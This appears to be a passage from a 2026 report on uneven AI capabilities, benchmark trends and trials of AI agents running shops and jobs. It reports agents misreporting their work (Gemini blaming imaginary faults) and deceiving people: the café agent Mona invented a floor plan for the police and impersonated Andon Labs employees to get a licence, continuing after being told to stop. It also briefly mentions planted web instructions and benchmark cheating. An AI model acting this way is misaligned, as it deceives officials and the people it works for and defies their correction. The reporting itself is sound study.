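The second is whether a user can give the model the context it needs. A programmer can paste in the code and a marketer can paste in the brief. In the ChinaTalk interview *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Toner says that most jobs can't be reduced to a text file because their context is spread around an organization. A company could build a system to collect it, but she expects that much of the effort would have to be repeated at the next company.

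Her third explanation is that in some uses, people try to make the model fail. A scientist who uses AI to analyse data has no opponent. But an agent that reads web pages may come across hidden instructions planted by a criminal, and a military system faces an enemy with a strong motive to mislead it. The same model can therefore be reliable enough for a laboratory but far too easy to fool for use in a bank.

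The last is whether the work is physical. Toner says that in some materials research, robots can already mix powders and liquids and measure the results. Her husband, a chemist, builds parts in a machine shop, works out why they don't quite fit, and once taped a takeaway container to the apparatus. An experienced colleague could advise him over a video call, so giving that advice is a "cognitive" task by the usual definition. But Toner doubts that an AI without decades of hands-on experience could give advice as good.

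The two profiles above hardly measure how a model copes with missing context or with opponents, because testers supply all the information and don't usually try to trick the model. A model could therefore get a perfect profile and still struggle in an office. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a model's measured profile with the one its users experience. A large difference would mean either that people can't get the model to perform as well as it can, or that the tests don't resemble their work.

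### How long particular weaknesses lasted

The table gives rough dates for six weaknesses, and the starting points are somewhat arbitrary. For example, researchers had already noticed in 2020 that GPT-3 was unreliable at simple arithmetic, and counting from then would add almost three years to the time for mathematics.

| Weakness | Early record of it | What removed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
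| Mathematics | GPT-4, March 2023 | Reinforcement learning, inference scaling and automatic proof-checking | 28 months to an olympiad gold medal, 44 to the Riemann hypothesis |
| Text and detail in images | Image generators of 2021 | A better image model, with a language model directing it | About four years |
| Long unattended coding | The first popular agents, spring 2023 | Training on this kind of work | About two and a half years |
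| Learning unfamiliar games | ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | Better models, and software that preserved their reasoning | Six months |
| Continual learning | Experiments of 1989 | Nothing so far | Still missing in July 2026 |
| Household robotics | Moravec's paradox, 1988 | Nothing so far | Robots succeeded at 12% of tasks in 2026 |

**Mathematics.** Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 full marks for arithmetic, half marks for algebra and probability, and none for geometry or calculus. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) traces later progress at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems reached the silver-medal standard with 28 of 42 points, but experts had to translate the problems into formal language and the systems needed days of computing. A year later Google's Gemini Deep Think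 scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the human contestants' time limit.

Within a year, models were also solving research problems. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question from the 1970s about whether loops can cover a network so that every link lies on exactly two of them. In September OpenAI reported in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, so that test can no longer measure improvement. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November. Progress in mathematics did not slow as the problems became harder, probably because a computer can check a proof of any difficulty.

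**Text and detail in images.** Mollick has tested image generators for years by asking for an otter using wifi on a plane. In 2021 the result was barely recognizable. In November 2025 he asked Google's Nano Banana Pro for otter scientists explaining the history of the test in front of a whiteboard, surrounded by photographs of otters on planes. The picture, shown in *The Shape of AI*, had coherent text and consistent shadows, with no major spelling mistakes. Google had combined a better image generator with a language model that could plan the picture and look up facts for it.

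Until then, companies had worked around the problem by having models write computer code that produced slides, but the slides were dull. With Nano Banana Pro, Google's NotebookLM could draw each slide as a single picture, although users could not yet edit it. The improvement in drawing pictures did not fully carry over to reading them, and misread pictures still caused most of the errors in Google's test of easy questions a year later.

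**Long unattended coding.** In spring 2023 programmers became excited about AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 set its own next steps, but it often got stuck in loops. Two years later agents were good at short projects but still poor at long ones. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on AI research tasks in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but only half as high when both had 32 hours.

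Karpathy handed most of his coding over to agents in the last two months of 2025. If Wiblin is right that training specifically on such work made this possible, we shouldn't expect that training to have made the same models much better at unrelated tasks, such as organizing a conference.

**Unfamiliar games.** ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in simple video games without telling it the rules or the goal. Every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.43% in May.

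Part of the trouble came from the software that connected the models to the test. OpenAI was puzzled that Sol could solve an open problem in mathematics but fail at children's-level puzzles. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard software did not preserve Sol's reasoning from one move to the next. With software that kept the reasoning and condensed older material, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

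ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* separates the effect of a better model from the effect of preserving its reasoning. With the standard software, Astra scored 62.7% (press reports at launch said 66%). That is eight times Sol's score, and the gain must come from a better model. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored at least 96.7% on every setting, including the one with the least thinking. It used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people even when they won. ARC Prize also points out that, unlike most of life, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

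Cheaper models remain very uneven on these tests. Inkling 2 Small, released by Thinking Machines in November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A high score on ARC-AGI-2, at least, no longer requires a model from one of the largest companies. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of this year's contest for programs that run offline scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for last year's winner.

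**Continual learning.** The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that training a neural network on something new could make it lose what it knew, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This is the main reason companies freeze a model after training instead of letting it learn from each day's work. Dwarkesh Patel bases much of his scepticism about AI's near-term economic value on models' inability to learn on the job.

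Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, estimated how large an advance each of GPT-5's weaknesses would require. They expected ordinary engineering to fix nearly all of them. The exception was continual learning, which they thought needed a breakthrough about as important as the first reasoning models, though not a completely new kind of AI. One proposal is to attach a small module to the model and keep adjusting only that module as the model works. In August 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said many ideas close to existing methods might work.

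Margondai and colleagues still listed continual learning as missing in July 2026. Astra's game results don't contradict this, because Astra had to remember only what it had tried earlier in the same game, which is much easier than remembering what it tried last month. A good enough workaround may make true continual learning unnecessary for many jobs, just as an employee who kept perfect notes and reread all of them every morning could do a lot without forming any new memories.

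**Household robotics.** In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers found it easier to reason like an adult than to see and move like a small child. This still holds. Margondai and colleagues cite the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which found that robots succeeded at only 12% of household tasks. Factory robots do much better because engineers can arrange the work around them, whereas every kitchen is different. Robots also have few examples to learn from, because there is no equivalent of the internet for movement, and practising in the real world is slow and breaks things. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their definition, so an AI could reach 100 points and still be unable to load a dishwasher.

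These histories fit Toner's explanations fairly well. Computers can check proofs, run code and tell whether a player has won a game, while robots have to deal with the physical world. Continual learning fits less well. It relates to her point about context, but the obstacle is a defect in how neural networks learn, which would remain even if an organization wrote everything down.

### Does it matter which abilities lag?

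Tomas Pueyo's argument that AI will outgrow its jaggedness is partly arithmetic. An ability that is *d* points below the human level and improves by *g* points a year will reach that level in *d*/*g* years. If human ability stays the same and every *g* is above zero, the model will eventually be better than people at everything.

Toner accepts that this may happen in the long run, but she is concerned with the time before it does. Suppose a job needs three abilities, and a model starts ten points below the human level in each. If the abilities improve by ten points, five points and one point a year, they reach the human level after one, two and ten years. For eight years, the model is better than people at two of the three abilities but still can't do the job alone. During that time, firms that learn to combine people with AI can make large gains. Toner thinks forecasters should pay more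 attention to the order in which abilities arrive, instead of extrapolating the trend to its end and assuming that what happens along the way doesn't matter.

Mollick in effect replies to Pueyo that *g* may be close to zero for some abilities, in which case no realistic amount of time is enough. The best evidence for this is that models scored zero on storing memories in both 2023 and 2025. But these scores are weak evidence about the future, because an ability can stay at zero for years and then appear all at once when somebody finds the right method. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, also scored zero in GPT-4.

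Pueyo's assumption that the human level stays fixed is reasonable for mathematics or driving, but less so for tasks with an opponent. A bank's AI has to withstand the best attack that criminals can mount, and the criminals have AI too, so the bank's system could improve every year without becoming safe enough to use.

People who expect jaggedness to disappear also argue that once AI can do AI research, it can work on its own weaknesses. Toner takes this argument seriously. Such research could raise *g* for every ability, but it would help least where progress depends on slow experiments with robots or on information held inside organizations. Toner told ChinaTalk that she was not certain jaggedness would last, but thought people in AI underrated the possibility. Morris and colleagues also expect it to last, but allow that a sufficiently advanced AI might teach itself whatever abilities it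 lacked.

Evidence from the year since Toner's talk supports Pueyo's view more than hers for abilities that companies can test and reward. Puzzles that the best systems mostly failed in 2025 are now nearly solved, and models have passed the median person in a kind of game they played very badly in March. There is much less evidence that other abilities are catching up, though researchers also measure those less often.

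### Weaknesses that nobody fixed

Margondai and colleagues write that where AI overtakes experts, it usually goes from well below their level to matching or exceeding it in one or two years. This is true of the cases they discuss, but those cases exclude the weaknesses that persist. We therefore can't infer from them how often AI overtakes experts, or that any weakness will disappear within a few years of being noticed.

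Fixed weaknesses are also more visible, because benchmarks show the rapid improvement and companies publicize it. *Cognitive Dark Matter* argues that abilities missing from the training data also tend to be missing from benchmarks, so developers may not notice that their models lack these abilities, or work on adding them.

A fairer method is to take a complete list of weaknesses from one date and see what became of every item. The 43 points that GPT-5 failed to get in October 2025 can serve as such a list, although the evidence about what has happened to them since is patchy:

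- It lost three points on reasoning, for working out rules from examples and adapting to feedback. The ARC-AGI results suggest that the best models have closed most or all of this gap.
- It lost six on visual processing. Khoja and Hiscott reported that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on a test of spatial reasoning, up from 43.8% for GPT-4o, while people averaged 88.9%. Pictures were still the main source of errors in Google's test in November 2026.
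- It lost four for inventing facts. Astra's result on Artificial Analysis's test suggests that the problem has shrunk but is still common.
- It lost ten for storing memories, and that ability was still missing in July 2026.

The other 20 points were mostly for speed, working memory and hearing, for which there are few comparable new results. Of the four gaps, one has largely closed in about a year, two have narrowed, and one has not visibly changed. Khoja puts the chance of a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028 at 50%. Storing memories is worth ten points, so no model can score above 95 without it.

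Even this list probably leaves out some weaknesses. Psychologists identified the ten abilities by studying how people differ, so an ability that nearly every adult has to the same degree would not show up in their statistics. Employers don't test whether applicants will remember the next day that they were hired, for example, because nearly every adult will. A model may lack other abilities so ordinary that no one has named them.

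## Trials in which AI agents run whole jobs

Giving an agent a whole job can expose weaknesses that nobody thought to test. Researchers have run such trials at several levels of realism, from single professional tasks with full instructions to a café with staff and customers. The more controlled trials are easier to score and repeat. The realistic ones include more of what makes jobs hard, but each is a single case, and it is difficult to know how well a person would have done instead.

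### Professional tasks with full instructions

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In one, a technician for a touring band must draw a one-page stage plan showing each musician's microphones, amplifiers and loudspeakers. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average, and the agent gets all the information it needs at the start.

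For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's. They were not told which was which, although a model's style sometimes revealed it. When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1. Experts rated its work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost to professionals was that they had not fully followed the instructions. For GPT-5, it was bad formatting. Gemini and Grok also often promised a file but did not provide it. Other experts later reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost. In about 29% of their ratings, they judged it unfit for use, including 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, they thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

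GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts, but this saved them little time. An expert took 109 minutes on average to review work that would have taken 404 minutes to do from scratch, and then had to redo whatever fell short. Counting the time for review and rework, trying GPT-5 once made the work only 1.12 times as fast. Even a model that never fell short would have made it only about 3.6 times as fast, unless the experts also spent less time reviewing.

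Models soon did much better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that this model, from spring 2026, won or tied 84.9% of the time. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) published results from its own version of the test. It uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player 400 points ahead should win ten games for every one they lose. The professionals' work was rated 1,000, and Claude Fable 5 scored 1,818. By that formula, graders would prefer the professional's work about once in a hundred comparisons. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded on 3 July, Wiblin puts the chance at under 5%.

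However, the graders in this version are AI models, and they may be too generous. On the Artificial Analysis scale, GPT-5.5's rating of 1,531 implies that it would beat the professionals about 95% of the time, ten points more than OpenAI's own figure, which also counts ties. Human experts are unlikely to be that close to unanimous, since two experts in the original study agreed on a comparison only 71% of the time. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time. Wiblin accepts that people might rate the AI's work lower, but notes that less than a year earlier, AI graders still preferred the human work. The improvement is therefore real, even if the size of the lead is uncertain.

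By November, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with a rating of 1,866, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. But the company had started anchoring the scale to a DeepSeek model instead of the professionals' work, so the new ratings can't show whether AI's lead over people has grown.

The test leaves out much office work. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that require talking to other people, using a company's own software or relying on unwritten knowledge. The university grants manager whom Toner describes spends much of her time on such tasks.

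### Freelance projects

Freelance projects also come with a clear brief, but they tend to be longer. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from such projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The work includes architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. According to Scale AI, the median project took about 11.5 hours and paid $200.

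Three people compare each of the AI's attempts with a paid professional's work and decide by majority vote whether it fails, meets or exceeds that standard. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, so the scores depend much less on individual taste than GDPval's do.

The best agent succeeded at 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 464*). The July figure predates the autumn's major releases. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* attributes the rise to what were then the newest models.

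In autumn 2025, the best models matched professionals almost half the time on GDPval but only one time in forty on the freelance projects. Both tests give clear instructions, so unclear instructions can't explain the gap. Project length probably explains part of it, since Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on longer tasks. Many of the freelance projects also require an agent to judge how something looks, moves or sounds, and models are worse at this than at working with text.

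Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect AI models with higher scores to be more useful, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for even a very high score to show that AI could take over a profession. Clients usually hire freelancers for work they can hand over with a brief. Someone at the client's firm still has to decide what to commission, and neither test covers that.

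### A month of office work

AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis launched on 18 June 2026, is closer to ordinary office work. It has 91 tasks in four projects, each representing several weeks of work in data science, product management, banking operations or industrial strategy. People from companies such as Google and McKinsey helped write the tasks. According to *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the agent has to find what it needs among nearly 2,000 files, including more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other. It might have to produce a financial model or a board presentation.

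AI graders check each piece of work against a list of requirements and compare the quality of its analysis and presentation with that of another model's work. Claude Fable 5 had the best results at launch but met every requirement on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the requirements. Wiblin reported the 3% figure in July.

Within the same month, Fable won almost every comparison on GDPval and completed almost nothing in full on AA-Briefcase. Much of the contrast comes from the scoring. A model only has to do better than one professional to win on GDPval, and that professional may also have missed something. On AA-Briefcase, one missed requirement prevents full completion. The launch results include no score for people, so we don't know how often an experienced manager would have met every requirement.

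But the strict scoring only partly explains the low figure, because the stronger models also failed about half of the individual checks. They passed about 55% of the checks that depended only on the instructions and about 40% of those that required information from five or more files. Weaker models often overlooked files or handed in nothing usable. The stronger ones more often did most of a task but missed some of its requirements, including ones hidden in the files.

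In some ways AA-Briefcase is also easier than a month in an office. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the model does each task separately, and that later tasks may come with standard versions of earlier work. So an early mistake can't ruin the rest of the month, and it matters little that the model can't remember what it did last week. But the agent has no internet access and can't ask anyone a question, as many employees would if two emails contradicted each other.

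Newer models are clearly better at this test. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 146 Elo points more than Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026). By early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, 158 points ahead of Opus 5. Artificial Analysis changed how it calculates the ratings in between, so the two gains do not add up exactly, but together they suggest that Sonnet 5.5 would beat Fable 5, June's leader, about 85% of the time. The ranking does not include the share of tasks each model completes in full, so the 3% figure describes the models of June 2026 and is probably too low for those of December.

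Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1* is a similar test of the newest models, with 120 tasks from 24 areas of law. To pass, the work must meet every requirement and contain no serious fabrication. The best model, a legal version of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 20.8%, and the ordinary version scored 15.0%. At least in law, full completion is still uncommon for the best models of late 2026.

### A simulated business and public projects

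In the trials so far, someone tells the agent what to produce, but running a business also involves deciding what to do. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine with the goal of making as much money as possible. The model can choose its stock, prices and suppliers.

According to Wiblin, models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. The test's makers estimate that a good human player could make more than $60,000. This assumes a rather odd strategy of bargaining suppliers down until the stock is almost free, then selling only items with very high profit margins, such as family-sized bags of Doritos. The models do not stop to work out how to win the game, which Wiblin thinks any sensible person would do.

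The scores also reflect more than ability. Some recent models made less money than earlier ones because the simulation rewards ruthlessness and their developers had trained them to behave more ethically, so an employer might well prefer them despite their lower scores.

Instead of a simulation, the AI Village project gives several models their own computers and a real-world goal, such as raising money for charity or organizing an event, and lets them work together or compete. Toner describes a contest to sell merchandise in which Google's Gemini lost and then wrote a blog post blaming technical faults, such as a publish button that did not respond. An editor's note explained that nearly all of these faults were imaginary. Gemini had been clicking in the wrong places without realizing it.

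Wiblin lists the project's best results up to July 2026. The models raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise, recruited 39 people for an experiment and attracted 98 subscribers to a newsletter. They also organized an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. He finds these results unimpressive, but they are hard to judge because nobody gave a group of people the same goals and tools. Many newsletters by unknown human writers also have fewer than a hundred readers.

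Wiblin also had trouble judging how fast the models were improving, because the projects, the models and the software around them all changed over the one to two years of the trial. Earlier models forgot what they were doing and became so confused about their own situation that people had to step in. Newer models have these problems much less, but they spend too much time planning and too little carrying out their plans.

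### Real shops

In 2025, Anthropic put Claude in charge of a real but very small shop, in a trial called Project Vend. The shop was a fridge in the company's office with a device for taking payments. Claude decided what to stock, set the prices and discussed orders with employees.

Toner finds it remarkable that this worked at all, and then describes what went wrong. Claude showed little interest when someone offered it $100 for drinks that cost $15. It sometimes told customers to send their money to an account it had made up. When employees began asking for cubes of tungsten, a heavy and expensive metal, it sold metal goods at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. It also told one customer that it would be waiting beside the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie.

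In 2026, Andon Labs gave agents far more responsibility at a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, where they hire staff, order supplies, attract customers and apply for permits. The account below comes from Wiblin and describes both businesses as of early July.

The café's agent, Mona, manages two baristas through the messaging program Slack. It arranged electricity and broadband, dealt with Swedish bureaucracy and usually ordered enough coffee and food for the day. But it sometimes missed an order deadline, and the café had nothing to sell. When fresh tomatoes kept going bad, it ordered canned ones for the sandwiches. It also bought 120 eggs, although the café had no way to cook them.

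Some of Mona's mistakes were more serious. It invented the floor plan that it sent to the police with an application for outdoor seating. It also pretended to be an employee of Andon Labs to get an alcohol licence. After the company found out and told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. Better planning would not fix this, and an agent that was more capable but no more honest might deceive people more convincingly.

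The café had sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, but in two months its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. At that rate, the remaining money would have lasted about a week. Wiblin points out that most new cafés run by people also fail, usually within a few years, so he considers this one a partial success for being able to serve coffee at all. The baristas deserve some of the credit. Nobody ran a similar café with a human manager and the same budget, so we can't tell how much of the loss Mona caused and how much was normal for a new café.

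Luna, an agent based on Claude, runs the San Francisco shop. It handled daily operations fairly well, although it had some trouble with staff schedules. It also ordered too many toilet seats for the bathroom and put the extras on sale. After three months, the shop's balance had dropped from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of the high rent. Luna gave almost no thought to long-term strategy. A human manager would have had to pay the same rent, but might have spent more time working out how to earn it.

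### Which failures have become rarer

Agents now less often lose track of what they are doing. The AI Village's models no longer need people to rescue them from confusion, and Wiblin's account of the two shops includes nothing as strange as the navy blazer. Failing to hand in any work has also become mainly a problem of weaker models. In 2025, some of the leading models on GDPval often failed to provide the file they had promised, but on AA-Briefcase this was typical of the less capable models.

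AI models now rarely invent facts in some kinds of work. On the legal test, the most careful models made a serious fabrication in about 3% of tasks, but they had been given the relevant documents. Mona invented a floor plan while working on a real application, for which nobody had gathered everything it needed.

Two failures show less sign of disappearing. Even strong models overlook requirements, which was the main reason models lost on GDPval in 2025 and a leading cause of failure on AA-Briefcase in 2026. They also neglect strategy, as models did in the vending simulation and the San Francisco shop. Strategy is among the tasks that a computer can't easily mark, and Wiblin thinks companies also prefer to improve what models already do well. He says models still fail at messy work, but less catastrophically than before.

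### Is the gap between clean and messy work closing?

Models may soon be able to do whole jobs if they are improving faster at messy tasks than at clean ones, but if they are improving more slowly, the gap between the two could delay this for many years. Wiblin considers this one of the most important open questions in forecasting AI's effects, and argues that existing tests can't be used to answer it because there is no common scale for progress on both kinds of task. It isn't clear what it would mean for a model to get 20% better at clean tasks and 10% better at messy ones. The table shows how different the measures are.

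| Trial | What the result measures | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Work as good as a professional's or better | 47.6% (September 2025) | 84.9% (spring 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects done as well as by a freelancer | 2.5% (October 2025) | 16.1% (July 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | Tasks that met every requirement | 3% (June 2026) | None published in the ranking |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Money at the end, starting from $500 | About $1,000 (mid-2025) | About $10,000 (July 2026) |
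| Stockholm café | Money in the bank | $18,000 (at opening) | $2,000 (after two months) |
| San Francisco shop | Money in the bank | $94,000 (at opening) | $64,000 (after three months) |

Even the two percentages at the top are hard to compare, because which test shows faster improvement depends on the measure. GDPval rose by 37 percentage points and the Remote Labor Index by 14, but the success rate on the Remote Labor Index became more than six times as high, while the rate on GDPval less than doubled. The improvements look similar when measured by the odds, or the number of successes for each failure, which became about six times as high on GDPval and about seven and a half times as high on the Remote Labor Index. Neither test is especially messy, and there is no obvious way to compare either of them with a café's bank balance.

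It may be easier to vary the messiness within a single test. In a small experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions for GDPval tasks to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out what the task required. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether vague instructions were becoming less of a handicap.

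AA-Briefcase offers a hint that one kind of messiness is becoming less of a problem. Artificial Analysis found that all models did worse when they had to combine information from more files, but the strongest models lost less accuracy than weaker ones. However, this compares models in a single month, and searching through files is only one part of messy work, which can also involve waiting months to find out whether a decision was right.

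If Andon Labs' shops began to make a profit in competition with human managers, Wiblin would take that as a major sign that AI was close to doing entire jobs. A single shop could be profitable because of a good location or staff, so a more convincing trial would include several shops, some managed by AI and some by people, all on the same budget.

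## Long-run measurements of capability: steady, accelerating or in jumps

Opinion of AI fell in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed people, and recovered within a few months. If progress itself had slowed, measurements of ability should have flattened at about the same time. Two research groups, Epoch AI and METR, have tracked models consistently for long enough to check. They mostly use tasks that a computer can mark, so their results apply better to coding and mathematics than to work that is harder to mark, such as running a café.

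### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is informative for only a few years, because it can't separate models that all score near zero or near 100%. Epoch AI gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and slope *α* for each benchmark, so that the following formula fits the known scores as closely as possible:

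expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, one at 150 73%, and one at 170 95%. Going from 170 to 190 adds only four percentage points, because the model already answers almost every question correctly. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 180 and the same slope, the same improvement raises the score from 27% to 73%. Epoch uses models that have taken both benchmarks to put the two on one scale, so it can compare a model from 2022 with one from 2026 even if they never took the same test.

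The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium thinking setting, 150. Because GPT-5's score was chosen, it is more useful to ask whether the scores of the best models before and after it lie on one line.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, describes the best score to date as rising steadily until reasoning models arrived in mid-to-late 2024, then steadily again at about twice the rate. GPT-5 came out about a year into the faster period, and the trend has no dip around its release.

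Epoch AI found this acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, part of the acceleration since 2024 was limited to the kinds of work companies chose to train models on, and people using models for other work would have noticed less of it.

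### How METR measures a time horizon

An index score has no everyday meaning, so METR expresses ability in hours of human work, which it starts measuring by timing people on tasks. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), uses 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take people seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Working out how to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. An eight-hour task requires making a financial program run 30 times as fast by writing code for graphics processors.

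Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, which took 2,529 hours. For most tasks, METR defines the length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent now gets six tries at each task, and people review any run in which it may have cheated, for example by passing the automatic marking without doing the work.

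METR next fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the length of the task, *t*. It can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. METR's finding that 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as 50% ones corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. On such a curve, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks.

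The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Across 13 models released since 2019, the horizon had doubled about every seven months.

These hours measure the difficulty of the task, though people often misread them as the time an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do.

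### From seven months to less than four

The doubling time has roughly halved since then. Shortly after GPT-5's release, the AI safety researcher who posts as ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated the doubling time separately for different years in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its measurements with more tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, an article about the revision, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up so much of companies' computing budgets that they could no longer expand it as quickly. METR's November figure does not show this drop yet.

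| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| ryan_greenblatt, 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| ryan_greenblatt, 2025 up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | About 3.5 months | About 10 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

tdo (2025) noted at the time, in *tdko's Shortform*, that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. OpenAI had released o3 less than four months earlier, so this was a rate of one doubling every six and a half months. Claude Opus 4.5 followed GPT-5 by three and a half months and reached about five hours, a rate of one doubling about every three months. People who found GPT-5 underwhelming and Opus 4.5 exciting were therefore responding to a real difference, though even GPT-5's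 gain over o3 kept up with the trend of the previous six years.

Comparisons between two models are also very imprecise. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which ranges from almost no progress since Opus 4.5 to a thirteenfold gain. METR's Cotra had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and the Opus 4.6 result made her think this was much too low. In November, METR's longest horizon for a public model was 27 hours.

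### The November 2026 update

By spring the best models could do nearly everything in METR's suite of tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), used new tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, along with some open-ended tasks.

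On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. That is about three and a half eight-hour days, though news reports described it as about a work week. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025, so it doubled nearly five times in 20 months, or once every 4.2 months. This is slower than METR's fitted trend of one doubling every 3.6 months, but the comparison is crude because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people whom METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

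Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did.

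However, the scores for designing tests are improving. METR rated the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". METR has no doubling time for this kind of work, because it has only a few such tasks and their scores do not translate into hours. Its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers who had examined the claims that GPT-4 was getting worse, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

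Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, mentions another weakness of the update. METR mostly estimated how long the new tasks would take people instead of timing them. Paying several experts to spend a week on each of dozens of tasks would be slow and expensive, and the tasks might be too easy for the next models by the time the experts finished.

### The jump at Claude Mythos

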